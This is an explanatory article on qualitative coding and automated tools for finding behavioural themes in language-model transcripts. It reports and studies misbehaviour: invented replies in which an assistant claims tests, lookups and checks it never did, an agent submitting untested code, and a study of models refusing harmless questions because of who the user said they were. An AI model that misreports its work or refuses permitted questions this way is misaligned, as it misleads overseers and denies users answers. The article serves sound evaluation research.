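# Automated tools for finding themes in language-model outputs

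## Qualitative coding and its use on model outputs

Qualitative coding is a method for studying text. An analyst reads a passage, attaches a short label to what it shows, and later looks for patterns among the labels. Sociologists and psychologists developed the method for interviews and field notes. Researchers now also use it on the output of large language models, because most of that output is text and there is far more of it than anyone can read. Some researchers let software, usually a second language model, propose the labels. It is harder to test whether these proposals help people discover behaviour they would otherwise miss than to test whether they save time.

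The labels, such as "apologises before refusing", are called *codes*. A *codebook* lists the codes with their definitions, and a *theme* is a broader pattern that joins several codes. The *subject model* is the model under study, and a *coding model* proposes or applies codes. A *transcript* is the record of what the subject model produced. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a command line, the transcript includes every step it took.

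### What a score leaves out

Developers mostly measure a model by the share of tasks it completes on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers or automatic tests. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, point out that developers can learn little from this score about how or why an agent failed, which makes it hard to know what to fix. Pass rates and step counts do not distinguish a software agent that finds a bug, patches it, verifies the patch and submits from one that searches, hits a dead end and submits anyway. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, call such measures "process-blind".

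The usual next step is for a researcher to write a checklist of failures, which people or an LLM judge (a language model that decides whether a text meets a stated description) then use to mark each transcript. Social scientists call this *deductive coding*. It produces counts that can be compared between models, but it finds only the failures that the researcher foresaw. If the checklist omits "reports a test that it never ran", a transcript with that behaviour is either marked as having no failures or put in a catch-all category such as "other error".

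In *inductive coding*, the analyst starts without a list of codes and develops them while reading the transcripts, so the codes can cover behaviours that nobody expected. This takes time and a good deal of judgement about which behaviours deserve a code.

### Grounded theory

The sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss developed grounded theory, the best-known form of inductive coding, in the 1960s while studying how hospital staff treat dying patients. They chose the name because the theory is built from the data. *The Constant Comparative Method of Qualitative Analysis* (Glaser, 1965) set out the procedure and became a chapter of their 1967 book, *The Discovery of Grounded Theory*. Some researchers at the time coded all their material first and then used it to test a hypothesis. Others skipped systematic coding and wrote down ideas as they read. Glaser wanted researchers to code explicitly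 but stay free to revise their ideas as they went.

The central rule is *constant comparison*. Each time analysts code a passage, they compare it with earlier passages under the same code. In Glaser's example, researchers used the code "social loss" for hospital nurses' remarks about dying patients, such as "He was so young" and "What will the children and her husband do without her?" The researchers began to explain differences in care by comparing these remarks. Nurses regarded some deaths as a greater loss than others, and the care they gave tended to vary accordingly. They also revised their estimate of the loss as they learned about a patient's education or marriage.

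Glaser expected that after coding three or four passages under one code, an analyst would start thinking about the idea behind them instead of the next passage. The rule is then to stop coding and write a *memo*, a note that develops the idea as far as the data support it.

For Glaser, a category reaches *saturation* when further passages add nothing new to it, and the analyst then stops coding such passages. For instance, once the researchers had found that age was the baseline for social loss, they stopped coding remarks about age. They still coded the case of an 85-year-old woman whose death the nurses considered a great loss because of her "wonderful personality", since it went against the pattern. In studies of models, saturation usually has a wider sense, meaning the point at which new transcripts stop adding categories to the codebook.

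An analyst who skips repeated instances of a behaviour can't count model failures, because they have no record of how often each one occurs. Glaser said this plainly, and left the testing of a theory to other methods. A researcher who wants both to discover behaviours and to count them therefore has to code twice, first inductively to build the list and then deductively to apply it to every transcript.

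Later writers divided the work into stages. Lu and colleagues, who built a program that automates them, define three. In *open coding*, the analyst labels notable content in each document. In *axial coding*, a term that Strauss and Juliet Corbin introduced in 1990, the analyst links those labels across documents, for example as cause and consequence, and groups them into categories. In *theoretical coding*, the analyst fits the categories into one coherent account. Different schools use different names. The sociologist Kathy Charmaz speaks of initial and focused coding before the theoretical stage. *Sport Administrators' Perspectives on Advancing Safe Sport* is an ordinary study that follows her version, beginning with a line-by-line reading of interviews.

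In a later essay, *Conceptualization*, Glaser insisted that a concept names a pattern the analyst finds by comparing many incidents. He ruled out impressions from a single incident and ready-made concepts forced onto the data.

### Thematic analysis and content analysis

Many researchers want to find patterns in their data without building a theory. *Using thematic analysis in psychology* (Braun and Clarke, 2006) describes a six-phase method for doing this. The analyst reads the whole data set, ideally more than once, before coding anything, then generates codes, sorts them into candidate themes, reviews the themes, defines and names them, and writes the report. During the review, the analyst first rereads the extracts under each theme to check whether they belong together, then rereads the entire data set to check whether the themes fit it and whether the earlier coding missed anything.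 Analysts move back and forth between the phases as needed.

For Braun and Clarke, a pattern counts as a theme if it matters for answering the research question, and frequency alone does not decide this. In a study of how talk shows discussed lesbian and gay parents, Clarke identified six key themes, which appeared in as few as 2 and as many as 22 of the 26 shows. Similarly, a behaviour that appears in two of a thousand language-model transcripts may be the one that a safety researcher most needs to know about.

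They also object to the common phrase that themes "emerge" from data, because it leaves out the person who noticed the pattern, judged it interesting and chose to report it. Even an inductive analyst brings assumptions along. They distinguish a *semantic* reading of what the words openly state from a *latent* reading of the ideas or assumptions beneath them. A latent reading is already an inference with human speakers, and it is a larger one with a language model, because it is uncertain what, if anything, lies behind the model's words in the way that an assumption lies behind a person's remark.

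In content analysis, researchers typically fix their categories and rules, apply them to every text and report how often each category appears, often with a measure of how closely the coders agreed. The three methods therefore differ mainly in their results. Grounded theory is supposed to produce an explanation, thematic analysis a set of interpreted patterns, and content analysis a table of counts.

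In practice, the boundaries between these methods are loose. Braun and Clarke noticed many studies that they called grounded theory "lite", which used the coding procedures without developing a theory. Glaser and Holton (2004) were more critical. In *Remodeling Grounded Theory*, they complained that researchers picked out pieces of the method and used its name for a "rhetorical legitimating effect". The complaint also applies to some work on language models, where "grounded theory" can mean little more than that people read transcripts and made a list of failures. Such a list may still be useful, but it does not explain why the failures happen.

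### A small example

Suppose an analyst has four replies from the same assistant. The replies are invented, and a real study would need more than four, but these are enough to show the steps.

| What the transcript shows | The assistant's reply | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The user wanted a bug fixed. The assistant edited the file and ran no tests. | "I've fixed the function, and all the tests pass now." | reports a test it did not run |
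| The user wanted a summary of a report. The file failed to open. | "The report blames rising costs mainly on staffing." | summarises a file it could not open |
| The user asked about a Sunday train. The assistant had no access to a timetable. | "I checked the timetable, and the 9:15 runs on Sundays." | reports a lookup it did not make |
| The user wanted a column of figures added up. The assistant added it once, correctly. | "The total is 4,812. I went through it twice to be sure." | reports a second check it did not make |

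The codes come from open coding, and each closely describes a single passage. Comparing them shows that in every case the assistant presents work as done although the transcript contains no such work, so "presents undone work as done" would serve as the theme.

Comparing the replies also shows that in three of them the assistant explicitly claims to have done something (run a test, looked something up or checked a second time), while in the reply about the report it only implies that it read the file. The analyst might write a memo asking whether the explicit claims appear when users seem likely to want reassurance, and then look for more transcripts that could count against the idea. If later transcripts keep fitting the theme without changing it, the theme is saturated.

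Scoring the replies would have missed much of this. The total of 4,812 is correct, and the 9:15 may well run on Sundays, so a benchmark that checks final answers would mark both replies as right. A checklist with "wrong answer" and "refusal" on it would miss the same problems. A careless analyst could also have grouped the same four codes under "sounds confident". That theme covers all four replies but also thousands of perfectly good ones, so a developer would learn almost nothing from it.

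### Measuring agreement between coders

Another analyst might have coded the four replies differently. To find out how much the result depends on the person, researchers often have two people apply the same codebook to the same texts, without consulting each other, and compare the results. Simple percentage agreement flatters the coders, because two people who guessed at random would still agree some of the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960. According to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, the first table in Cohen's article had two clinical psychologists sorting people into schizophrenic, neurotic and brain-damaged. The formula for Cohen's kappa, as *Measuring agreement among several raters* gives it, is

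κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement to expect by chance. The numerator is the agreement the coders reached beyond chance. The denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders each decide whether a code applies to each of 100 replies. Each answers yes for 50 replies, and they agree on 80, so observed agreement is 0.8. By chance, both would answer yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the replies and no on another 0.25, so chance agreement is 0.5. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* compares this case to two observers who each toss a fair coin. Kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

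Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the behaviour is rare. Suppose two coders each answer yes for 10 replies in 100 and give the same answer on 90. Chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is only about 0.44 despite the 90% raw agreement. Most of the matching answers are on replies that both coders marked no. Of the 10 replies each coder marked yes, the other coder also marked only 5.

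Researchers often describe kappa values using the scale by Landis and Koch, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and values above 0.80 are "almost perfect". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors read images of broken shoulders, uses these bands but describes them as arbitrary.

A high kappa shows that people can apply a code consistently, but not that the code is meaningful. Two coders would reach a kappa of 1 on "the reply contains a question mark" without learning anything about the model. Coders who have trained together on the same definitions may also share the same mistakes. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people with a background in software engineering independently labelled each of 536 failure cases from multi-agent systems. A fourth person then reviewed the full transcripts, the three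 sets of labels and the evidence, and decided on the final label. All three first coders fully supported that label in only 187 cases, or about 35%, and none of them did in 100 cases. The fourth annotator also removed 16 labels on which all three had agreed. Those removals rest on one person's reading, so the first three may have been right in some of the 16 cases.

Low agreement is equally hard to interpret, because it may mean that a code is vague or that one coder saw something the other missed. Glaser designed constant comparison to leave some room for the vagueness that helps people have ideas, not to bring two analysts to the same result.

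### Coding agent failures by hand: MAST

The best-known codebook for the behaviour of language models is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* to find out why teams of agents, which divide up a task and send each other messages, often barely outperform a single agent. Six experts applied grounded theory by hand to more than 150 transcripts, each spending over 20 hours. This work produced 14 failure modes in three categories, including "step repetition", "loss of conversation history", "fail to ask for clarification" and "ignored other agent's input".

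To check the definitions, three annotators labelled 15 transcripts and reached a kappa of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then gave the finished list to a language model, whose labels agreed with human ones at a kappa of 0.77, and had it label 1,642 transcripts. The frequencies they report come from this second, deductive pass, in which the model applied categories that people had found.

*CooperBench* (2026) uses the same division of labour to study pairs of agents that write software together. Its team developed categories of failure through repeated rounds of qualitative coding and settled their disagreements before calibrating a language model to apply the categories. The model's labels matched those of human experts on 48 of 50 randomly sampled transcripts. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and it measures how closely the model applies the categories as people do, not whether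 the team had found all the categories worth having.

The same limit applies to MAST. A behaviour that occurs in one transcript in a thousand has about an 86% chance of never appearing in a random sample of 150, however carefully six experts read it. New kinds of system also fail in new ways. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that work for different parties and keep their information private, whereas the systems behind MAST shared a workspace and a central coordinator. Several failures in the new setting, such as "undiscovered capability", have no counterpart in MAST. Step repetition, conversation reset and loss of conversation history, which are in MAST, do not arise in the new setting because they require a shared process. Although MAST began as an inductive codebook, anyone who applies it unchanged to a new kind of agent is using it as a fixed checklist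 and can miss failures it does not list.

*Bridging Human Interpretation and Machine Representation* (2026), a survey of qualitative analysis with language models, classes MAST as a set of categories that organises what its makers observed without adding an interpretive explanation. That falls short of grounded theory by Glaser's standard, but it may be enough for a developer who needs to know which failures to look for.

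### Reviewing suggested codes: Act-ONOMY

In MAST, people produced the codes themselves. For Act-ONOMY, a codebook by Gao and colleagues that covers everything agents do, not only failures, software suggested codes and people reviewed them. This practice is known as *code suggestion*.

Gao and colleagues coded sentences from published papers in which researchers describe how agents behave, such as "combine information from multiple sources", rather than raw model output. They began with 780 sentences from 35 papers and set aside 116, from seven papers, for testing. After six co-authors removed off-topic material, 565 descriptions from 20 papers remained for building the codebook. The coding was only partly inductive, because the first version of the codebook took its top categories, including planning, reasoning and retrieval, from an existing theory of how language agents are organised.

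A language model then assessed each description and suggested a code. The six co-authors independently reviewed each suggestion and could accept the code, rename it, propose another or discard it. Several rounds of discussion followed. An intermediate version had 146 codes at the most detailed level, and the final one has 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 detailed codes, based on 158 of the descriptions. Each of the six spent more than 6 hours on annotation, the main annotator more than 20 and the second more than 10. Even with suggestions, the main annotator spent about as much time as each of the MAST experts, although the tasks differ too much for a real comparison.

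For the test, two of the authors first used 30 of the reserved sentences to clarify ambiguous definitions, then independently coded 20 they had not seen.

| Who coded the 20 sentences | Kappa, 10 actions | Kappa, 46 subactions |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Coding model and main annotator | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Twenty sentences cannot cover 46 subactions, so these figures are rough. Gao and colleagues also ran the coding model on the whole reserved set. It found no new actions and only small variations on existing subactions, which they take as a sign of saturation at the upper levels. A model given a codebook may tend to fit sentences into it, so this evidence is weaker than a fresh inductive reading by people would have been.

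A codebook built from papers reflects what researchers chose to describe. If researchers seldom write that an agent pretended to have finished, few sentences will support a code for that behavior. Some subactions in Act-ONOMY come from the theory alone, with no sentences from papers to support them.

Gao and colleagues then applied the codebook to real transcripts, where it helped them spot an agent skipping a test it knew it should run. The agent was working on a fault in Django, a popular web framework. It noted that it ought to test its change, observed that it could not run a server, and submitted the change untested. Four codes in a row traced the sequence, which they summed up as "submit anyway, without verifying". They then looked for the same pattern in 32 transcripts of that agent, and found an admission of this kind followed by submission in 4 of 16 failed runs and 1 of 16 successful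 ones. The numbers are too small to link the pattern to failure with any confidence, but it is real enough to look for elsewhere, and a success rate would not have revealed it. The study had no group of analysts who worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether six people reading the same 565 sentences unaided would have produced a better or worse codebook.

### Thematic analysis of wrong answers: "Who's Asking?"

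In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a short self-description of the user before factual questions and measured whether models still answered correctly. The correct answers did not depend on who was asking, but adding the description often made the models' answers wrong. On a set of biomedical questions, the accuracy of Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, fell from 40% to 18% when the description was unrelated to the question.

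The scores showed the size of the drop but not its cause, so Akpinar and colleagues used thematic analysis. They sampled 2,000 question-answer pairs in which the answer was correct with the description and wrong without it, or the reverse. One of the authors read through material and labelled some examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then extracted codes from all 2,000 entries and grouped them into themes, and the author discussed the grouping with it until both versions of the codebook matched, which took two rounds.

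The coding produced four themes. The largest was access to knowledge. In 868 cases the subject model claimed not to know something that it had answered without the description of the user, and in 229 it withheld information because of what it inferred about the user's intent. The second theme was relevance. The model remarked on a mismatch between user and topic in 565 cases, and in 206 it refused to answer because the question seemed irrelevant to that user. For example, it told a professional swimmer who asked who invented the hovercraft that the question did not seem related to swimming. The third theme was ethical restrictions, with 65 refusals of harmless questions and 33 diversions into ethics. When a user who introduced himself as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli, the model refused to assist with illegal activities. The fourth theme was identity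 confusion, with 35 cases in which the model treated the user's identity as its own. In one, it answered an orthodontist's question about a river as though it were the orthodontist.

This finding is clearly more informative about behaviour than the accuracy figures, because many of the "wrong" answers were refusals, not factual errors. A developer would treat a refusal quite differently from a factual error about Greece. Readers can also check the quoted answers themselves, which matters more here than a kappa score for agreement between coders would.

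The counts are less reliable. The codes overlap, and the sample contains only pairs in which the description changed the outcome, so 868 out of 2,000 is not the general rate of professed ignorance in the model's outputs. Only one person reviewed the codes, and Akpinar and colleagues report no agreement figure. The model used for coding was also one of the models studied, and nobody coded the sample without it to check what it had missed.

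One of their examples shows how much a code can depend on interpretation. A retiree who had volunteered to preserve Salvation Army records asked whether knee strength and walking ability are related in Parkinson's disease. The model replied that it lacked the relevant expertise and suggested a medical professional. Akpinar and colleagues explain that the model refused because it assumed the retiree was seeking medical advice. They may be right, but the reply never mentions the retiree. Counting it among the 229 cases in which the model withheld what it knew therefore requires a latent reading, since a semantic reading would place it with the 868 cases of professed ignorance.

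## How automated tools propose codes and themes

In *Who's Asking?*, a model extracted codes from 2,000 answers and grouped them, and one person checked the grouping. Most code-suggestion tools automate the same two steps for larger collections. Their makers call the codes features, properties or concepts. The tools differ mainly in how much of the data a model reads and how they handle codes that appear only once or twice.

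### Extract, embed, cluster and name

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a write-up of a short exploratory project on Google's Gemini models, describes a simple version of the common design. The researchers analyzed 100,000 chat transcripts in five steps.

1. They split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and its responses.
2. A coding model read one piece at a time and listed 10 to 20 notable features of it.
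3. An embedding model turned each feature into an embedding, a list of numbers that places phrases of similar meaning close together.
4. A clustering algorithm grouped the features whose embeddings lay close together, separately for user turns, thoughts and responses.
5. A language model received 100 random features from each cluster and gave the cluster a name of around five words.

This produced 20,000 features. That is presumably the number of named clusters, since 10 to 20 features for each piece of 100,000 transcripts would total millions.

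The clustering step replaces the analyst's comparison of passages. In grounded theory, an analyst who is unsure whether two passages belong together can reread both. In this design, an algorithm compares the embeddings of two short descriptions, and the model that names the cluster receives only the descriptions, not the transcripts.

Embeddings also tend to capture what a text is about more readily than how it behaves. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to search a collection for "model stuck in repetitive loop". The search returned a text about repetitive loops instead of one that kept repeating itself. When they clustered 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems, the clusters reflected the subject of the problem, such as money or time, rather than the style of reasoning.

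Embedding a description of the behaviour instead of the raw text should reduce this problem but may not remove it. For example, the embedding of a hypothetical code, "reports a test it did not run", may lie near that of "reports a lookup it did not make", which would lead to a useful theme about undone work. But it may equally lie near that of "runs the tests and reports the result", which would lead to a cluster such as "software testing" that mixes honest and false reports.

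### What the Gemini clusters contained

There were 20,000 cluster names, too many to read carefully, so the researchers had a language model rate the clusters from 1 to 100 by how interesting a safety researcher would find them. It rated ten at a time, with a few examples from each. The researchers found many interesting clusters, particularly among the thoughts. In some, the model being studied considered how many tokens (pieces of text) it could still generate, or whether a scenario was real or a role-play. In others, it got stuck in infinite loops. From reading examples, the researchers thought that even clusters with middling and low ratings described coherent behaviour, but the write-up doesn't report how often the transcripts in a cluster showed the behaviour in its name.

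They also trained logistic regressions, a simple kind of statistical model, to predict each of the 1,000 most common clusters of the language model's thoughts and responses from features of the user's turns. They scored the predictions by F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted occurrences that are real) and recall (the share of real occurrences that the regression predicts) and equals 1 when the predictions are perfect.

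A high F1 is hard to reach for a rare feature. Suppose a feature occurs in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a model flags 80 of them but also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That gives 80 true positives and 198 false positives, and an F1 of only 0.42.

| Feature to predict | Found in | F1 | Strongest predictor in the user's turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP status codes and errors | response | 0.89 | dependence on external resources |
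| Portuguese language | response | 0.85 | Portuguese phrases and quotes |
| Boxed final answer | response | 0.80 | mathematical word problems |
| Age estimation | thought | 0.78 | gender identification |
| Comparative analysis | thought | 0.53 | questions about images |

These are some of the best results, and the researchers called most of the successes obvious, such as predicting that a user who writes in Portuguese will get an answer in Portuguese. Comparative analysis had the fifth-highest score of any thought cluster, at 0.53, so nearly all the others scored lower. The features of a prompt mostly did not predict what Gemini would think or write.

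The regression may predict a behaviour poorly because the behaviour depends on details of the prompt that the features left out. The coding model may also contribute. It lists at most 20 features for each piece, so it can omit a behaviour that is present, and the regression then treats that behaviour as absent. This would make predictions worse even if the behaviour were perfectly regular. These omissions also make the size of a cluster a poor estimate of how common a behaviour is.

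### Sample features in the prompt

*LLM-Driven Feature Discovery* gave its coding model a prompt with more than 20 sample features, including "The model is depressed", "Talks about apples", "Uses markdown", "Sycophantic response" and one for awareness of being in an evaluation. The researchers evidently saw the risk of anchoring, because they added the instruction "Try not to anchor too much on any one of these". They did not report a run without the samples, so it is hard to tell whether a cluster about role-play, for example, came from the transcripts alone or partly from the list.

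The coding model was also told to prefer features that "represent novel or surprising behaviors" and are "neither so narrow as to apply to only a few examples" nor too broad to distinguish anything. It sees only one piece of one transcript, so it has to guess from its training what is surprising for Gemini and how many other transcripts share a feature. It can therefore easily leave out behaviour that is odd for Gemini but looks ordinary to the coding model. The requirement about narrowness could also discourage it from listing something that happens in only a handful of conversations, which a safety researcher may badly want to know about.

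A coding model probably needs some instruction about what to look for, because one that tried to list everything about a response would produce many trivial remarks, such as notes on punctuation. The prompt still introduces assumptions into the analysis, much like those that Braun and Clarke found in human analysts, so anyone who reads the resulting codes needs to see it.

### Concepts with inclusion criteria: LLooM

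An earlier tool, LLooM, gave each code a question for testing whether a text fits it. Researchers with large text collections had long used topic models, which group texts and describe each group by its keywords. In *Concept Induction*, Lam, Teoh and colleagues (2024), who built LLooM, found these keywords too vague for analysis. On a set of toxic comments, BERTopic, a topic model that clusters embeddings, produced the topic "women, power, female". LLooM produced "Criticism of traditional gender roles", with the question "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?"

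LLooM pairs each code with a question, called an *inclusion criterion*. A reader can use this question to see what the code is supposed to cover and to check whether the code applies to any given text, including texts that LLooM did not use to form it.

LLooM first has a language model pick quotes from each text and condense them into short bullet points. It then embeds the bullet points from all the texts and clusters them. GPT-4 proposes a name, a criterion and one or two examples for each pattern it finds within a cluster. Lam and colleagues did not ask it to name whole clusters, because clusters are often mixed and a name that fits everything in a mixed one tends to be vague.

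Next, a model applies each criterion to every text, choosing an answer from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" and giving a reason. LLooM can then repeat the process on texts that matched no concept, or matched only generic concepts that fit at least half the collection. An analyst can supply a seed phrase such as "social issues" to steer the search, and can edit, merge or split the concepts afterwards.

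Lam and colleagues compared one round of LLooM with BERTopic on several collections. BERTopic left 44% of 496 social media posts about feminism without a topic, and LLooM left about 10%. On political Facebook posts, BERTopic left 26% and LLooM left 2.5%. However, a tool can cover more posts by proposing broader concepts. One of LLooM's concepts for the feminism posts was "social media involvement", which can apply to many social media posts without being very informative to an analyst. LLooM also missed half of BERTopic's topics in that collection, including patriarchy and economic inequality.

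Lam and colleagues measured how many topics from human-made lists each method recovered, averaged over ten runs. On summaries of bills in the US Congress, LLooM recovered 74%, GPT-4 Turbo with a direct prompt 56% and BERTopic 29%. On Wikipedia articles, LLooM recovered 81%, about the same as the two versions of GPT-4 and more than BERTopic's 63%. The researchers suspected that GPT-4's training data included the Wikipedia labels. They used GPT-3.5 to match topics, and the resulting coverage figures differed from a manual count by 7 percentage points on average.

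LLooM's large advantage on the bills shows that condensing and clustering helped models of that generation. Current models can read far more text at once, so the gap may now be smaller. The test also measured whether LLooM could recover broad topics that people had already listed, such as "health" and "education", from texts written by people. Finding an unknown behaviour in a model's output is quite a different task.

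### Comparing models, and losing outliers

StringSight, an open-source tool on computer scientist Lisa Dunlap's website, applies the pipeline to model outputs. A coding model extracts behavioural properties from each response, such as "provides step-by-step reasoning" or "uses technical jargon". The program embeds and clusters these properties, then calculates how common each cluster is for each model and whether it is associated with higher or lower scores. Users can analyse responses one at a time or have the coding model compare two models' responses to the same prompt. Users who already have a list of behaviours can use a deductive mode.

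*So What's the Vibe?* (Dunlap, 2026), a doctoral thesis on such methods, argues that the ability to measure and understand models' behaviour now limits their development more than their capability does. The statistics in StringSight help with this by letting a developer look first at the behaviours that separate a new model from an old one or that accompany low scores. But they can't show that a cluster is meaningful. A cluster called "communication style" might differ significantly between two models and still mix five unrelated habits. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) leaves more of the search to a person, who looks for clusters unique to one model on a map of agents' actions.

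StringSight by default samples five conversations and then writes its own extraction prompt, according to its *API Reference*. This fits the prompt to the data better than a fixed list of sample features would, but five conversations are unlikely to include anything rare.

The clustering step can also lose rare behaviour. StringSight uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that forms clusters where many embeddings lie close together and leaves isolated ones out. By default, a cluster needs at least five properties, and outliers stay unassigned. If the coding model records that an agent deleted a log file in three of 2,000 transcripts, those three descriptions are too few to form a cluster of their own. The user can choose to assign outliers to the nearest cluster instead, but then the deletions may end up under a heading such as "file management".

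Other clustering algorithms put every item in some cluster, and an analyst may then discard the smallest ones. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) includes an example with 98 outputs from agents that decide whether to grant someone access. Two clusters held 58 and 37 outputs, and the analysis treated the other three, with one output each, as negligible. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour but strange for a security check, because one unusual decision to let somebody in could matter more than the other 97 outputs.

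### Features from inside a model

Sparse autoencoders are another source of codes. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts a language model's internal activity into a long list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the list tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs. A language model labels a position by comparing ten phrases that activate it with ten that do not.

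Jiang and colleagues passed texts through Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and recorded which of about 61,000 labelled features activated. The method also works on the output of closed models, because the model that processes the text need not be the one that wrote it. It checks every text for the same features, including ones that a coding model might leave out. In part of the training data for another open model, Tulu-3, Jiang and colleagues found an odd link between mathematics prompts and the word "hope", which came from answers containing the phrase "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3 had learned to repeat the phrase, even on some programming questions. A language model that searched the same data for correlations did not find this link.

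Labels from automated tools can be very literal. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compared a sparse autoencoder with a pipeline that extracts, embeds, clusters and summarises differences between two models. When a new version of Gemini used more tables, the pipeline's description was that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The autoencoder's description referred to more use of the pipe and hyphen characters that make up a table.

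Jiang and colleagues found larger differences with autoencoders than with language models, at between a half and an eighth of the cost. Kempf and colleagues used an improved pipeline and found little difference in accuracy between the two methods. They also tested both on a model whose training had led it to assume that the user was female. Neither method found the assumption, and when Kempf and colleagues reread the responses, the model had never put it into words. A tool that reads only outputs can't suggest a code for something the outputs don't show.

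### Automating grounded theory: AutoTraceGT

Lu and colleagues designed AutoTraceGT to follow grounded theory more closely. It uses language models with different instructions for open coding, axial coding, codebook management and theoretical coding. The models compare the text of the codes directly instead of measuring the distance between embeddings. In tests, the program recovered most of the failure types in human-made lists.

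In open coding, a model reads one transcript in chunks of 50 messages and carries a short memo from each chunk to the next. It divides the steps into episodes and writes a record for each, consisting of a code, a span and a quote. For the invented assistant that claimed to have tested its bug fix, the record might be:

- code: "claim unperformed check"
- span: steps 7–9
- quote: "I've fixed the function, and all the tests pass now."

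The span and the quote let a person find the passage and disagree with the code. The model also adds a note on why it chose the code and what remains uncertain.

Under the prompt's rules, a code must name a kind of behaviour, not an action. If a program requests the same directory three times, "requests directory listing repeatedly" is a bad code and "re-examines same ground without advancing" is a good one. The model must also avoid terms such as "hallucination" and "agent", and rewrite any code that it could have written before reading the log. Lu and colleagues evidently wanted codes based on the log rather than on general knowledge about AI failures. However, the preference for interpretation can introduce errors. If an agent lists a directory again to check for a new file, the literal code is still true but the interpretive one is wrong.

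In each round of axial coding, the program draws 30 new transcripts at random, and a model groups their codes into categories. Each category has a name, a definition, a list of supporting codes and a note on whether it appears in failed runs, successful runs or both. The model also records relations between categories, such as one behaviour tending to interrupt another, and must cite codes or memos as evidence. It lists codes that fit nowhere as "underdeveloped" and notes what further data might develop them. A category with a single member may stay if the model marks it as thin, so the record can include a behaviour that appears only once, which a minimum cluster size of five would remove.

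A codebook manager, also a language model, then compares the round's categories with the codebook so far, which is the program's version of constant comparison. It can add, merge, split or flag each category, and confirm, extend, add or contradict each relation. It logs each decision. Its instructions favour merging whenever a compatible category exists.

Lu and colleagues traced one category, "edit application errors", through ten versions of a codebook for software agents. The category first covered edits that the system rejected or that immediately broke the program code.

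| Version | Supporting members | Proposals merged into the category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | none (the manager adds the category) |
| 2 | 15 | misapplied edits |
| 4 | 40 | misdirected or speculative editing; syntax and edit recovery |
| 5 | 47 | misapplied edits and corruption |
| 6 | 55 | fragile edit outcomes |
| 7 | 64 | syntax/error introduction; misapplied edits |
| 9 | 77 | editing/tool misuse errors |
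| 10 | 84 | editing mistakes and duplication; syntax-breaking edits |

Most of these merges are sensible. "Misapplied edits" appeared twice under the same name, and a codebook with ten near-copies of one category would be hard to use. The merger of speculative editing in version 4 is more doubtful. The manager's reason was that speculative edits lead to the same misapplied changes and syntax failures. But a syntax check in the editor would catch a missing bracket and wouldn't stop an agent from changing a file on a guess, so a developer would want separate codes for the two problems. Readers can at least see the decision in the log, which they couldn't do with a clustering algorithm.

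The instruction to favour merging affects the number of categories. When Lu and colleagues reran these later stages on the software transcripts with equal weight on adding and merging, the codebook had 26 categories instead of 20, though its overall content remained very similar by their embedding measure. There is probably no correct number, but someone who reads only the shorter codebook can't tell which distinctions the manager removed.

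After the last round, another model does the theoretical coding. It receives the codebook and the log but no new transcripts. It chooses a core category, describes the others as conditions, consequences or modifiers of it, and writes an explanation of six to ten sentences, with a list of tensions the explanation doesn't resolve. For agents on a shopping website, the core category was "ritualized non-diagnostic search", an obscure name for continuing to search without using what the pages show. The theory for a set of web-browsing agents was much plainer. Successful and failed runs differed in whether the agent checked its work before declaring the task finished, which a developer can look for in new transcripts.

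### The stopping rule

AutoTraceGT stops reading when the codebook appears saturated. After each round, it calculates the share of the manager's actions that are "add", and it stops once this share has been below 0.2 for two rounds in a row. In the invented run below, each action deals with one proposed category.

| Round | Transcripts read so far | Actions | "Add" actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
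| 1 | 30 | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 90 | 12 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 120 | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 150 | 11 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 180 | 12 | 1 | 0.08 |

The share falls below 0.2 in round 3, but round 4 adds three new categories, so the count restarts. The share is below the threshold in both rounds 5 and 6, so the program stops after 180 transcripts.

The process stops even though the last two rounds added three categories in total. Saturation here means that new categories make up a small share of what the manager handles, though some may still appear. The share also depends on how finely the axial coder divides its material. Five new categories among 30 proposals give a share of 0.17, which counts towards stopping, while two among eight give 0.25, which does not.

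Lu and colleagues chose 0.2 because it was the smallest threshold at which every data set finished within a reasonable computing budget. Many runs ended well below that threshold. In 12 runs on software agents, the median share in the final round was about 0.06. When the threshold was lowered to 0.1, one of the coding models read an average of seven more batches, or about 210 more transcripts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their rule differs from saturation as qualitative researchers understand it. Glaser's test was whether new passages still add to an existing category, which a count of new categories can't measure.

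### Behaviours that the sample misses

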